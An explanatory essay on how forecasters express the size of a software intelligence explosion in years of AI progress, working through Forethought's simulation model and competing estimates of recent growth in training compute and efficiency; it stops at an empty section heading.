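# Measuring a software intelligence explosion in years of AI progress at recent rates

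## What a "year of AI progress" means as a unit

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Some recent forecasters have estimated the size of such an explosion, often as the number of years of AI progress, at the recent rate, that would happen within one calendar year or less. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts the chance of more than three years of progress in under a year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues,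 2026) describes the explosion more loosely, as years of advances arriving within months.

A "year of AI progress" measures an amount of progress by how long it would take at recent rates, much as a light-year measures a distance by how long light takes to cross it. Forecasters count the factors of ten by which effective compute grows, then divide by the number gained in a typical recent year.

### From training compute to effective compute

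*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually written as FLOP. In *Situational Awareness*, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cites Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (2019) and about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (2020), or 75 times as many. Such ratios soon become unwieldy, so researchers state them in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and multiplying two factors is equivalent to adding their OOMs. Three OOMs are a factor of 1,000, half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a little under two OOMs.

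Developers can also get a better model out of the same hardware by improving *training efficiency*, which doubles when reaching a given level of performance takes half as much training compute. Researchers measure it by fixing a level of performance on a test and tracking how much training compute is needed to reach it as methods improve. OpenAI did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 44, or 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), between 2012 and 2019. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses this figure as one of its measures of software improvement.

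*Software progress* is broader than training efficiency and includes every source of AI progress except more compute: algorithms, data, post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant) and scaffolding (the surrounding code that lets a model use tools or work in steps). Some of it lets new systems do existing tasks with less compute, and some lets them do things no earlier system could. Eth and Davidson point out that the second kind is hard to quantify. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5 for dialogue and adding a simple interface, and it is not obvious how many OOMs of progress that was. The usual workaround is to estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If scaffolding raises a model to the level of one trained with five times the compute, it counts as a factor of five, or 0.7 OOMs.

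*Effective compute* measures hardware and software on one scale, as training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since a reference date. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A developer who spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run in 2025 would then have 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute relative to 2020. If training efficiency improved another thousandfold while hardware stayed the same, effective compute would rise to 10³⁰ FLOP, although the training run would still use only 10²⁶. In these terms, a software intelligence explosion is a fast rise in effective compute that comes from better software, with AI systems doing the research.

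### The conversion

To turn a gain in effective compute into years, divide it by the gain of one recent year, with both in OOMs:

years of progress = OOMs gained / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The logarithm converts the yearly factor into OOMs. Most authors put that factor at about 10. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, derive it from compute growth of 4.2 times a year and algorithmic improvement of 3 times a year. A factor of 10 is 1 OOM a year, so a million-fold gain in effective compute, or 6 OOMs, equals six years of progress.

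A claim of "ten years of progress in one year" means that effective compute grows ten-billion-fold in twelve months on unchanged hardware.

If effective compute grows exactly tenfold a year, one OOM equals one year of progress, and writers switch between the two units without comment. Forethought estimates that after AI fully automates AI research, software could improve by 6 to 16 OOMs before it reaches effective limits (the point beyond which it cannot become more efficient on given hardware), and restates this as 6 to 16 years of progress. This makes it easy to forget that the number of years depends on the assumed growth rate. If effective compute had been growing fivefold a year, a gain of 6 OOMs, or a million-fold, would equal 8.6 years of progress instead of 6.

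### Total size and compression

Forecasters use this unit for two different quantities. *Total size* is how many years of progress the explosion produces before it fades, however long that takes. *Compression* is how many years of progress occur within one calendar year.

An explosion can be large in total size but modest in compression, or the reverse. Suppose software gains 2 OOMs a year for six years and then runs out of room. At the usual baseline, that is twelve years of progress in total, about as much as Davidson and colleagues expect software to deliver before it reaches physical limits (they estimate roughly 12 OOMs, with large uncertainty). But each calendar year would contain only two years of progress, which is below the lower of Forethought's two thresholds. Now suppose software gains 3 OOMs in four months and then stops. This explosion is a quarter of the size, but it fits three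 years of progress into one calendar year. Davidson and colleagues consider something close to this second case fairly plausible. In their version, a rapid software explosion slows down after about 3 OOMs, and better and more plentiful chips then drive slower growth. They also describe a scenario in which software gains 6 OOMs or more within months.

The room left for software to improve limits how many years of progress can fit into one. If only 8 OOMs remain, ten years of progress can't happen in one year, however fast research goes. Forethought therefore gives two conditions for ten years of progress in one. Effective limits must be more than 10 OOMs away, and returns to research must stay favourable until software is close to those limits.

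The length of the calendar window also matters. Forethought gives separate probabilities for windows of one year and four months. Three years of progress in four months is nine times the recent rate, but if there were no further progress that year, the average for the year would be three times the recent rate.

Compression over a period also differs from the speed of progress at a single moment, though the two are easy to confuse. In a simple model from Chan and colleagues, without bottlenecks from compute or data, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress runs more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of it takes about five weeks. At a steady 4.5 months each, nine doublings would take 40.5 months, so the 17 months contain a little under three and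 a half years of progress, an average speed-up of about 2.4. The average is much lower than the final speed because it includes the slow early doublings.

### Overall years and software years

The years in that last calculation cover only software, because 4.5 months is an estimate of how long software improvements have been taking to double training efficiency. A *year of software progress* is the advance that software alone produced in one recent calendar year. A *year of overall progress* is larger because it also includes the contribution of growing compute.

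With hardware fixed, only software improves, but Forethought converts its results into years of overall progress so that they can be compared with the progress people have seen, which came from both. It assumes that software supplied half of recent progress. If overall progress is 1 OOM a year, software contributes 0.5 OOMs a year, a factor of about 3.2. A thousandfold software gain then equals six years of software progress or three years of overall progress. Forethought says that its "3 years in 1 year" means six years of software progress in one year. On the same two assumptions, other gains convert as follows.

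| Gain in effective compute | OOMs | Years of overall progress | Years of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 100,000 times | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 billion times | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Published forecasts use both kinds of year, so their figures need converting before they can be compared. In *Situational Awareness*, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that AI researchers could get through a "human-decade of algorithmic progress" in under twelve months, and he calls this conservative. He is counting only algorithmic progress, at about 0.5 OOMs a year, so his decade comes to 5 OOMs. Forethought's ten years in one, to which it gives a chance of only about 20%, come to 10 OOMs, a gain 100,000 times as large. In overall years of AI progress, Aschenbrenner's forecast is five in one,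 between Forethought's thresholds of three and ten. He is still more bullish than Forethought, but by much less than a direct comparison of the two ten-year figures suggests.

Fixed hardware is a simplifying assumption, and Forethought expects compute to keep growing during the explosion. If compute and software contribute equally to AI progress, compute growth at its recent rate would add another half a year of overall progress per calendar year.

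Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the phrase "century in a decade" to describe technological progress in general. This progress is not measured in effective compute, so the conversion above does not apply.

### Where the convention came from

The models of AI "takeoff" that circulated around 2023 already divided OOMs by OOMs per year. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the gap between the two was 4 OOMs of effective compute. In a toy version of the model where AI doesn't help with the research, effective compute grows by an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, so closing the gap takes eight years.

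Those eight years are calendar time, because Davidson divided the distance by a forecast of future speed. The later convention divides by the *past* rate instead, so the result measures the amount of progress. A slide deck on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, has the numbers for both calculations. Its median case has a distance of about 3.5 OOMs and a future speed of about 1.3 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts roughly three calendar years. It also puts growth over the preceding decade at about 1 OOM a year, so the same distance would be about three and a half years of progress in the later unit.

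*Situational Awareness* brought this way of counting to a much wider audience in 2024. Aschenbrenner used the phrase "counting the OOMs" for adding up the gains from compute and algorithms and predicting future capability from the total. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and argued that another 100,000-fold rise in effective compute would bring a second jump of the same size by the end of 2027.

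Forethought also measured AI progress against familiar models in its 2025 papers. In March, Davidson and colleagues expressed the room for software improvement as about four "GPT-sized" jumps. Each jump was three orders of magnitude, about the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By August, Forethought was giving its headline results in years of AI progress.

Years of AI progress are an appealing unit largely because readers have lived through some of them. Few people have any feel for a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so they learn little from a forecast of one. Forethought uses familiar examples, counting three years from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and another three from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Someone who used those systems as they came out can at least try to imagine a change of that size happening within twelve months.

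## How the Davidson and Houlden model turns software doublings into years

Forethought's probabilities of about 60% and 20% come from a simulation simple enough to run by hand. It begins when an AI company deploys *ASARA* (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), which can fully automate AI research. For concreteness, Forethought supposes that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation then calculates how long each software doubling takes as software approaches effective limits.

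The model converts doublings into years as its last step. Forethought assumes that software has recently been doubling every three months, so four doublings make one year of software progress. With software supplying half of recent progress, eight doublings make one year of overall progress. Three years of overall progress in one calendar year therefore takes 24 doublings, and ten years takes 80.

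### The feedback loop

Research in the model has two inputs, cognitive labour (the thinking that goes into better software) and compute for experiments, which stays fixed. AI systems do all the research, so when software doubles, so does the cognitive labour available to improve it. The model also assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or assess legal risk.

Forethought starts from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

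rate of software improvement = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software, R is research input and a is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, and β is above 0 because improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Research input is proportional to L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour, C is experimental compute and α is the weight of labour.

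With C fixed and L proportional to S, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(αλ−β). A doubling of software therefore has two opposite effects on the growth rate. The extra AI labour raises it by a factor of 2^(αλ), and the harder problems lower it by a factor of 2^β. Forethought defines p = αλ and r = αλ/β, which gives the rule at the centre of the simulation:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

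The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The *returns to parallel labour*, p, are the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel labour doubles overnight. At the median value of 0.3, twice the labour raises the pace by 23%. The value of p determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down.

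This way of combining labour and compute means that more labour always helps, however little compute each AI researcher has for experiments. Forethought calls this an important assumption. If experiments were a hard bottleneck, extra labour would eventually add almost nothing.

Left alone, the rule has an absurd consequence. With r above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter and software becomes infinitely good in a finite time. Forethought avoids this by setting a ceiling and subtracting the same amount from r after every doubling:

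fall in r per doubling = starting r / number of doublings to the ceiling

The model assumes that r falls by the same amount with each software doubling, reaching zero at the ceiling, where progress stops. Progress starts to slow earlier, as soon as r drops below 1. Counted in doublings, that happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and 72% of the way if it starts at 3.6. The steady fall is a guess, and Forethought says it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within one order of magnitude of its limits.

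The simulation has four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software speed-up from ASARA | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to effective limits (OOMs) | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Forethought draws values from these ranges at random, applies the rule, and repeats this many times. For the distance to limits, every value in the range is equally likely. For the other three inputs, ranges that span the same ratio are equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 8 is as likely as one between 8 and 32.

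### The starting pace

The three-month doubling time is based on an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. That estimate covers pre-training, the initial training run on a large body of data. Forethought shortens it to 6 months to include improvements in post-training.

The figure drops from 6 months to 3 because the definition of a doubling changes. The simulation depends on how much research the AI systems can do, so it measures software in equivalent parallel copies. Software doubles when an improvement is as useful for research as running twice as many copies of the same AI.

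When training efficiency doubles, a company can train a more capable model on the same hardware, as if it had twice the compute. Forethought estimates how many doublings in the number of AI copies would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, and Forethought settles on 2. Each doubling of training efficiency therefore counts as two doublings of "software", so a doubling of training efficiency every 6 months means a doubling of software every 3 months.

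ASARA shortens this further. At the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. Forethought estimated the speed-up in several ways:

- Researchers who answered a survey question about the total gain from abundant cognitive labour gave answers that imply a speed-up of 10. Questions about separate sources of speed-up implied 28.
- Asking researchers how much less each person would get done with less compute implied 21.
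- The research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives 5 for an AI less capable than ASARA and 417 for one more capable.
- The economic equation above gives 15. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Every estimate for ASARA itself is above the median of 8 that Forethought uses. Forethought chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems will probably have sped up research before ASARA arrives and taken some of the easiest gains. The correction is reasonable, but its size is a judgement, and doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast.

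### Returns to research

The estimate of r starts with data on computer vision, where each doubling in the number of researchers came with about 1.4 doublings in training efficiency. Forethought then makes five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Higher training efficiency also gives more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
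| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with its own easy gains | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 compares two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch estimates that training efficiency doubles every 9 months. OpenAI's measurement, which counts less of the gain from methods that only work on larger hardware, shows a doubling every 16 months. For the last adjustment, Forethought assumes that r falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of software progress and that software gains about 3 orders of magnitude by 2030.

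The final value is close to 1, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown, and each adjustment is large enough to matter. Given the range from 0.4 to 3.6, r has a 58% chance of starting above 1. Forethought's estimate that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate comes from this figure.

The first adjustment is especially speculative because it depends on the same exchange rate between capability and parallel copies that turned 6 months into 3. As a check, Forethought also estimates r from runtime efficiency alone, meaning how many copies a given amount of hardware can run. This gives about 1 to 2, so Forethought still thinks r is fairly likely to be above 1. But the check leaves out the deductions for fixed compute and fixed hardware in the table above, which would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8, where progress slows from the start. The case for r above 1 therefore depends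 heavily on how much making AI researchers smarter speeds up progress, compared with running more of them.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that claims about an explosion rest on weak data and misspecified models. Earlier estimates using the same kind of growth equation found a substantial chance that r exceeds 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The essay treats these estimates as suggestive but highly uncertain evidence, and recommends targeted experiments as the best way to make progress.

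### The distance to effective limits

To estimate how much further software can improve, Forethought compares AI training with human learning. If the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, then 30 years of learning, or about a billion seconds, takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose training ASARA takes 10²⁸ FLOP and the resulting system matches a human expert when run on as much compute as the brain uses. Its training would then be 10,000 times less efficient than the human's 30 years of learning. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, Forethought puts this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

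It then asks how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning, and multiplies together seven possible improvements.

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times | Scaling law for language models |
| Learning only relevant material | 3 to 10 times | Hours of focused study in a day |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 times | Judgement |
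| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Judgement |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | Rough calculation from IQ |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Judgement |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times | Judgement |

The largest item has the clearest derivation. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper implies that a language model should train on about 20 pieces of text for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model). The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, which play a similar role, but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, at one a second. If the same law held for brains, a model trained on the right amount of data could match a brain's performance with 4 to 5 OOMs less compute. No one knows whether it does, because brains are built very differently from language models.

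There is much less evidence for the other items. Forethought says it's hard to know how big the gains would be for the physical constraints and the learning algorithm. The four rows marked "judgement" account for 7 of the 14 OOMs at the top of the range.

The seven improvements total 4 to 14 OOMs. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between ASARA and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16 OOMs.

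This is far more than researchers have measured so far. Epoch found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch measured how little compute developers need to reproduce an old level of performance, while Forethought is estimating how much better a model they could train with the same compute. Forethought expects reductions in compute to run out sooner, because no method could train a human-level AI with a trivial amount of compute.

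### The median case by hand

The rule measures the distance to the limits in doublings. In a footnote, Forethought counts each year of progress as four doublings, so the median distance of 11 years becomes 44 doublings. The other median values are 0.375 months for the first doubling, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3.

After the first doubling, the exponent in the rule is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(−0.05) times as long as the first, or about 3% less time. Meanwhile r falls by 1.2/44, or 0.027. Repeating these two steps gives the following results.

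| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | r | Software speed-up | Years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 0.98 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.87 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 0.65 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 26 | 12.0 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 3.25 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 0.38 | 0.8 | 3.75 |

Software doubles 26 times in the first twelve months, which is 6.5 years of software progress or 3.25 years of overall progress at recent rates. This just passes Forethought's lower threshold.

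Most of the speed in this median run comes from deploying ASARA, and the feedback loop adds surprisingly little. Progress accelerates for less than three months, and only from 8 times the recent pace to a little over 9 times. By the end of the year it has slowed to about twice the recent pace, and after 20 months software improves more slowly than it did before ASARA. If software had kept improving at 8 times the recent pace, it would have doubled 32 times in the year and produced four years of overall progress.

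### A problem with the conversion

The figure of 44 doublings is doubtful because Forethought's conversions are inconsistent. The main text equates 6 to 16 OOMs with 6 to 16 years of progress at a growth rate of 10 times a year. The footnote uses a rate of four doublings a year, which is growth of 16 times, or 1.2 OOMs, a year.

A larger difficulty is that the footnote counts doublings of effective compute, while the simulation counts doublings in equivalent parallel copies. Each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of parallel copies. If the simulation used the footnote's doublings without conversion, the upper limit of 16 years would be 64 doublings. At eight doublings per year of overall progress, the largest possible explosion would contain only 8 years of progress. Yet Forethought reports an 18% chance of 10 years or more of progress within a single year.

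The footnote can be made consistent with the rest by assuming that compute contributes as much as training efficiency. Training efficiency doubles twice a year, so effective compute doubles four times a year, the rate given in the footnote. Eleven years of progress are then 44 doublings of effective compute. Compute is fixed during the explosion, so all 44 have to come from training efficiency, which is equivalent to 88 doublings of the number of parallel copies.

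Starting from the orders of magnitude gives a third answer. Eleven orders of magnitude of training efficiency are about 36.5 doublings, or 73 doublings in equivalent parallel copies. The choice among these answers changes both the median result and the largest explosion possible in the simulation.

| How the limit becomes doublings | Median limit | Doublings in the first year | Overall years in the first year | Largest possible total, in overall years |
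|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four software doublings per year of progress | 44 | 26 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Directly from OOMs of training efficiency | 73 | 33 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Eight software doublings per year of progress | 88 | 35 | 4.4 | 16 |

The published text does not make clear which conversion the simulation used. The 18% result rules out the first row if Forethought calculated its results as it describes. The median case then has somewhat more than three years of progress in one year, because a more distant limit makes r fall more slowly from the first doubling.

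### Results and variants

Forethought ran the simulation in its basic form and in two variants, with these results.

| Version | 3 years in 1 year | 10 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining time | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual build-up to ASARA | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Each figure is the chance of *at least* that much progress. Forethought warns against taking more than one significant figure seriously. When it reran the basic model to compare it with the variants, it got 56% and 17% for the one-year window, so differences of about a percentage point mean little.

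If software progress kept its initial pace after ASARA arrived, the one-year results would be almost the same. Three years of overall progress in one year needs an average software speed-up of 6, and ten years needs 20. In Forethought's distribution, the initial speed-up is at least 6 in 60% of cases and at least 20 in 17%, close to the 57% and 18% in the table. The feedback loop makes some runs faster and others slower, and over a year the two effects roughly cancel in the totals.

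The loop matters much more over four months. Making three years of overall progress in that time requires an average speed-up of 18, which only 21% of the initial speed-ups reach. Ten years requires 60, which none of them reach. But in the simulation, 41% of runs make at least three years of progress and 12% make at least ten. The extra cases are runs in which r starts high and software improves in a short, very fast burst.

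The retraining variant accounts for the time it takes to train new models. A company has to train new models to benefit from better software, and if progress keeps accelerating, a training run of several months soon becomes too slow. Forethought assumes that each time the pace of progress doubles, training time must halve, and that this uses up one doubling of software. In a typical run of the model where progress accelerates, the pace would otherwise double after about five software doublings, so with retraining it takes about six. The results hardly change, partly because the adjustment also makes slowdowns gentler, since developers can use longer training runs when progress slows.

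In the gradual variant, AI begins by adding 10% to the pace of software progress, and its contribution grows over five years to the full ASARA speed-up. Because the simulation now starts earlier, Forethought removes the deduction from r for progress before ASARA, which raises the median r to 1.7, and moves the median limit from 11 OOMs away to 14. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Forethought says both variants support its main conclusion that this is "somewhat unlikely". That is clearly right for the retraining variant. But the gradual variant's 32% is nearly twice the original figure, and the increase comes mostly from undoing two rough corrections.

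The basic model and the retraining variant leave out compute growth, which would also speed up software research. In the model's equation, doubling the compute for experiments would speed up software progress by 23% at the median values, and by about 50% if the extra compute also ran twice as many AI researchers. Forethought's separate *Speed-up calculator* lets training and inference compute keep growing at a constant exponential rate after automation. It estimates how much automation would speed up software progress even without a software intelligence explosion.

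The simulation also leaves out abrupt changes. AI might discover an entirely new approach to machine learning, or current methods might stop working shortly after ASARA. Forethought therefore expects that it has underestimated the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

### Is the precision misleading?

When Davidson posted the paper online, one reader objected that it looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. The paper estimates that a fundamentally better learning algorithm would bring a gain of 3 to 30 times, and the reader asked why it could not be 300 times, or 3 million. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The reader thought the paper understated how crude its estimates were, despite its many caveats, and that people who saw only the headline forecast would overestimate the evidence behind it.

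Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper is spent estimating the inputs from as many angles as possible. He said that writing out the mathematics lets others see the reasoning and try their own numbers. He agreed that the estimate for the learning algorithm was especially ungrounded. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess how large such gains might be, then had others review the answers. He also accepted that the true uncertainty about effective limits was much wider than the range he used, and that dramatic explosions therefore deserved more probability. But he rejected the claim that the paper had no evidence about the size of an explosion. In his view, r may already be below 1, and ten OOMs is a very large gain by historical standards.

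The objection undermines the ten-year figure much more than the three-year one. After another reader questioned the cap on gains beyond human learning, Davidson reran the simulation with the cap raised from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of more than fifteen years of progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

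## Which recent growth rate counts as one year

Nobody knows the baseline rate precisely, and several newer estimates are much higher than the usual figure of tenfold a year. With a higher baseline, one year stands for more progress, so the same explosion counts as fewer years.

Researchers know growth in training compute fairly well, at least up to 2025. Most of the uncertainty comes from the other component, growth in training efficiency.

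### Growth in training compute

The research institute Epoch AI tracks the training compute of AI models, using official figures where companies publish them and informal estimates otherwise. Its growth rates vary a little with the models and years it includes. Across AI models since 2010, it finds growth of 4.4 times a year, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. For notable and frontier models, it recommends 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of the trend. For frontier language models since 2020, it gives 5 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The 2026 edition of its *Trends in AI* dashboard gives the same rate.

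On a logarithmic scale these rates are close, at 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs a year. Multiplying them by the usual efficiency figure of 3 times a year gives a baseline of 12 to 15 times a year, so "about ten" is rounded down. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought multiplies 4.5 by 3 and describes the result as "over 10x". The exact product is 13.5, and at that rate a gain of 6 OOMs equals 5.3 years of progress, compared with 6 years at 10 times a year.

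Shorter windows give much less certain rates. For 2022 to 2024, Forethought cites Epoch's 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. If efficiency triples each year, the baseline could be anywhere from 4.5 to 35 times a year, and 6 OOMs could equal anywhere from 3.9 to 9.2 years of progress.

There are also reasons to think that compute growth has slowed. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research expects growth of about 3.5 times a year from then on. He multiplies growth in spending (2.6 times a year) by growth in computation per dollar (1.35 times). The older trend was faster partly because training runs kept getting longer, and he doubts that will continue. He also points out that by May 2025 few companies had released a model with much more training compute than GPT-4, which was then more than two years old.

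### Growth in training efficiency

To estimate training efficiency, researchers need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and capability is hard to track for long because models soon get nearly everything right on any given test.

The simplest method is to find two models of similar capability and compare their training compute. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 after using about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it did better than GPT-4 on several standard tests. The training compute needed for this level of capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 in 21 months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. This is a lower limit because DeepSeek-V3 was better than GPT-4, not just equal to it.

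The method can go badly wrong with few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain every month, which compounds to more than 200 million-fold a year. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI uses this comparison as a warning, and also reports a fitted trend of 30,000-fold a year at one level of capability.

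The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023 and measured capability by how well each one predicted text. The estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that every company had equally good software at any given time. The Epoch AI essay, written by someone who worked on the study, calls this assumption clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that without it, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

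Text prediction is also a poor measure of what developers now work on. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks), better data and scaffolding can all make a model more useful without improving its predictions much. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, therefore estimates that overall efficiency grew about 4.5 times a year in the two years to May 2025, while the part measured by text prediction probably grew somewhat less than 3 times a year. He says he reached the 4.5 figure by "eyeballing" gains, and that it depends heavily on the choice of tests, because competition programming improved far more than most other skills. Multiplying it by his estimate of 3.5 times a year for compute growth gives a baseline of about 16 times a year.

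A more systematic attempt to include these gains comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) on a single scale. Their method assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, provided enough other models connect the tests. To separate software from compute, they use a simple equation:

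capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the software. The researchers estimate k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. The average k across the three families is 0.168. Among frontier models, b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

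Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. With k = 0.168, the same equation converts this into a total baseline of 26-fold annual growth in effective compute. This is the product of about 6-fold growth in efficiency and 4.5-fold growth in training compute.

The baseline depends on k, and each LLaMA family provides only four data points for estimating it. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and a baseline of 16 times a year, so a gain of 6 OOMs would be five years of progress. Using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives k = 0.12 and a baseline of 98 times a year, so the same gain would be three years. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, their estimates of efficiency growth range from 1 to 50 times a year. Their central estimate rises to 9 times a year when they follow the models with the best software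 at each date instead of the most capable ones.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used compute most efficiently. The compute needed to match a capability level that other models had already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains from post-training. The author's overall guess, as Epoch AI reports it, is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

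| Source | What it measures | Efficiency growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Compute to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Redwood Research | Performance on useful tasks, about 2023–2025 | 4.5 times | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a level on a combined benchmark scale | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI essay | Efficiency of all training, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
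| MIRI | Compute to catch up with an existing level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |

The figure of 10 in the fourth row is the essay author's best guess after reviewing the other work. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day. He also finds such a high rate hard to accept when he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. He thinks better training data accounts for much of the gap and that some gains grow with the scale of training.

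These ranges are too wide to settle the baseline. But 3 times a year now looks low, because the baseline should include post-training and better data, and MIRI's figures describe catching up to the frontier, which is easier than advancing it. The most reasonable reading of the table is that software improves 4.5 to 10 times a year. With compute growing 3.5 to 5 times a year, the combined baseline is about 16 to 50 times a year.

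### Falling prices

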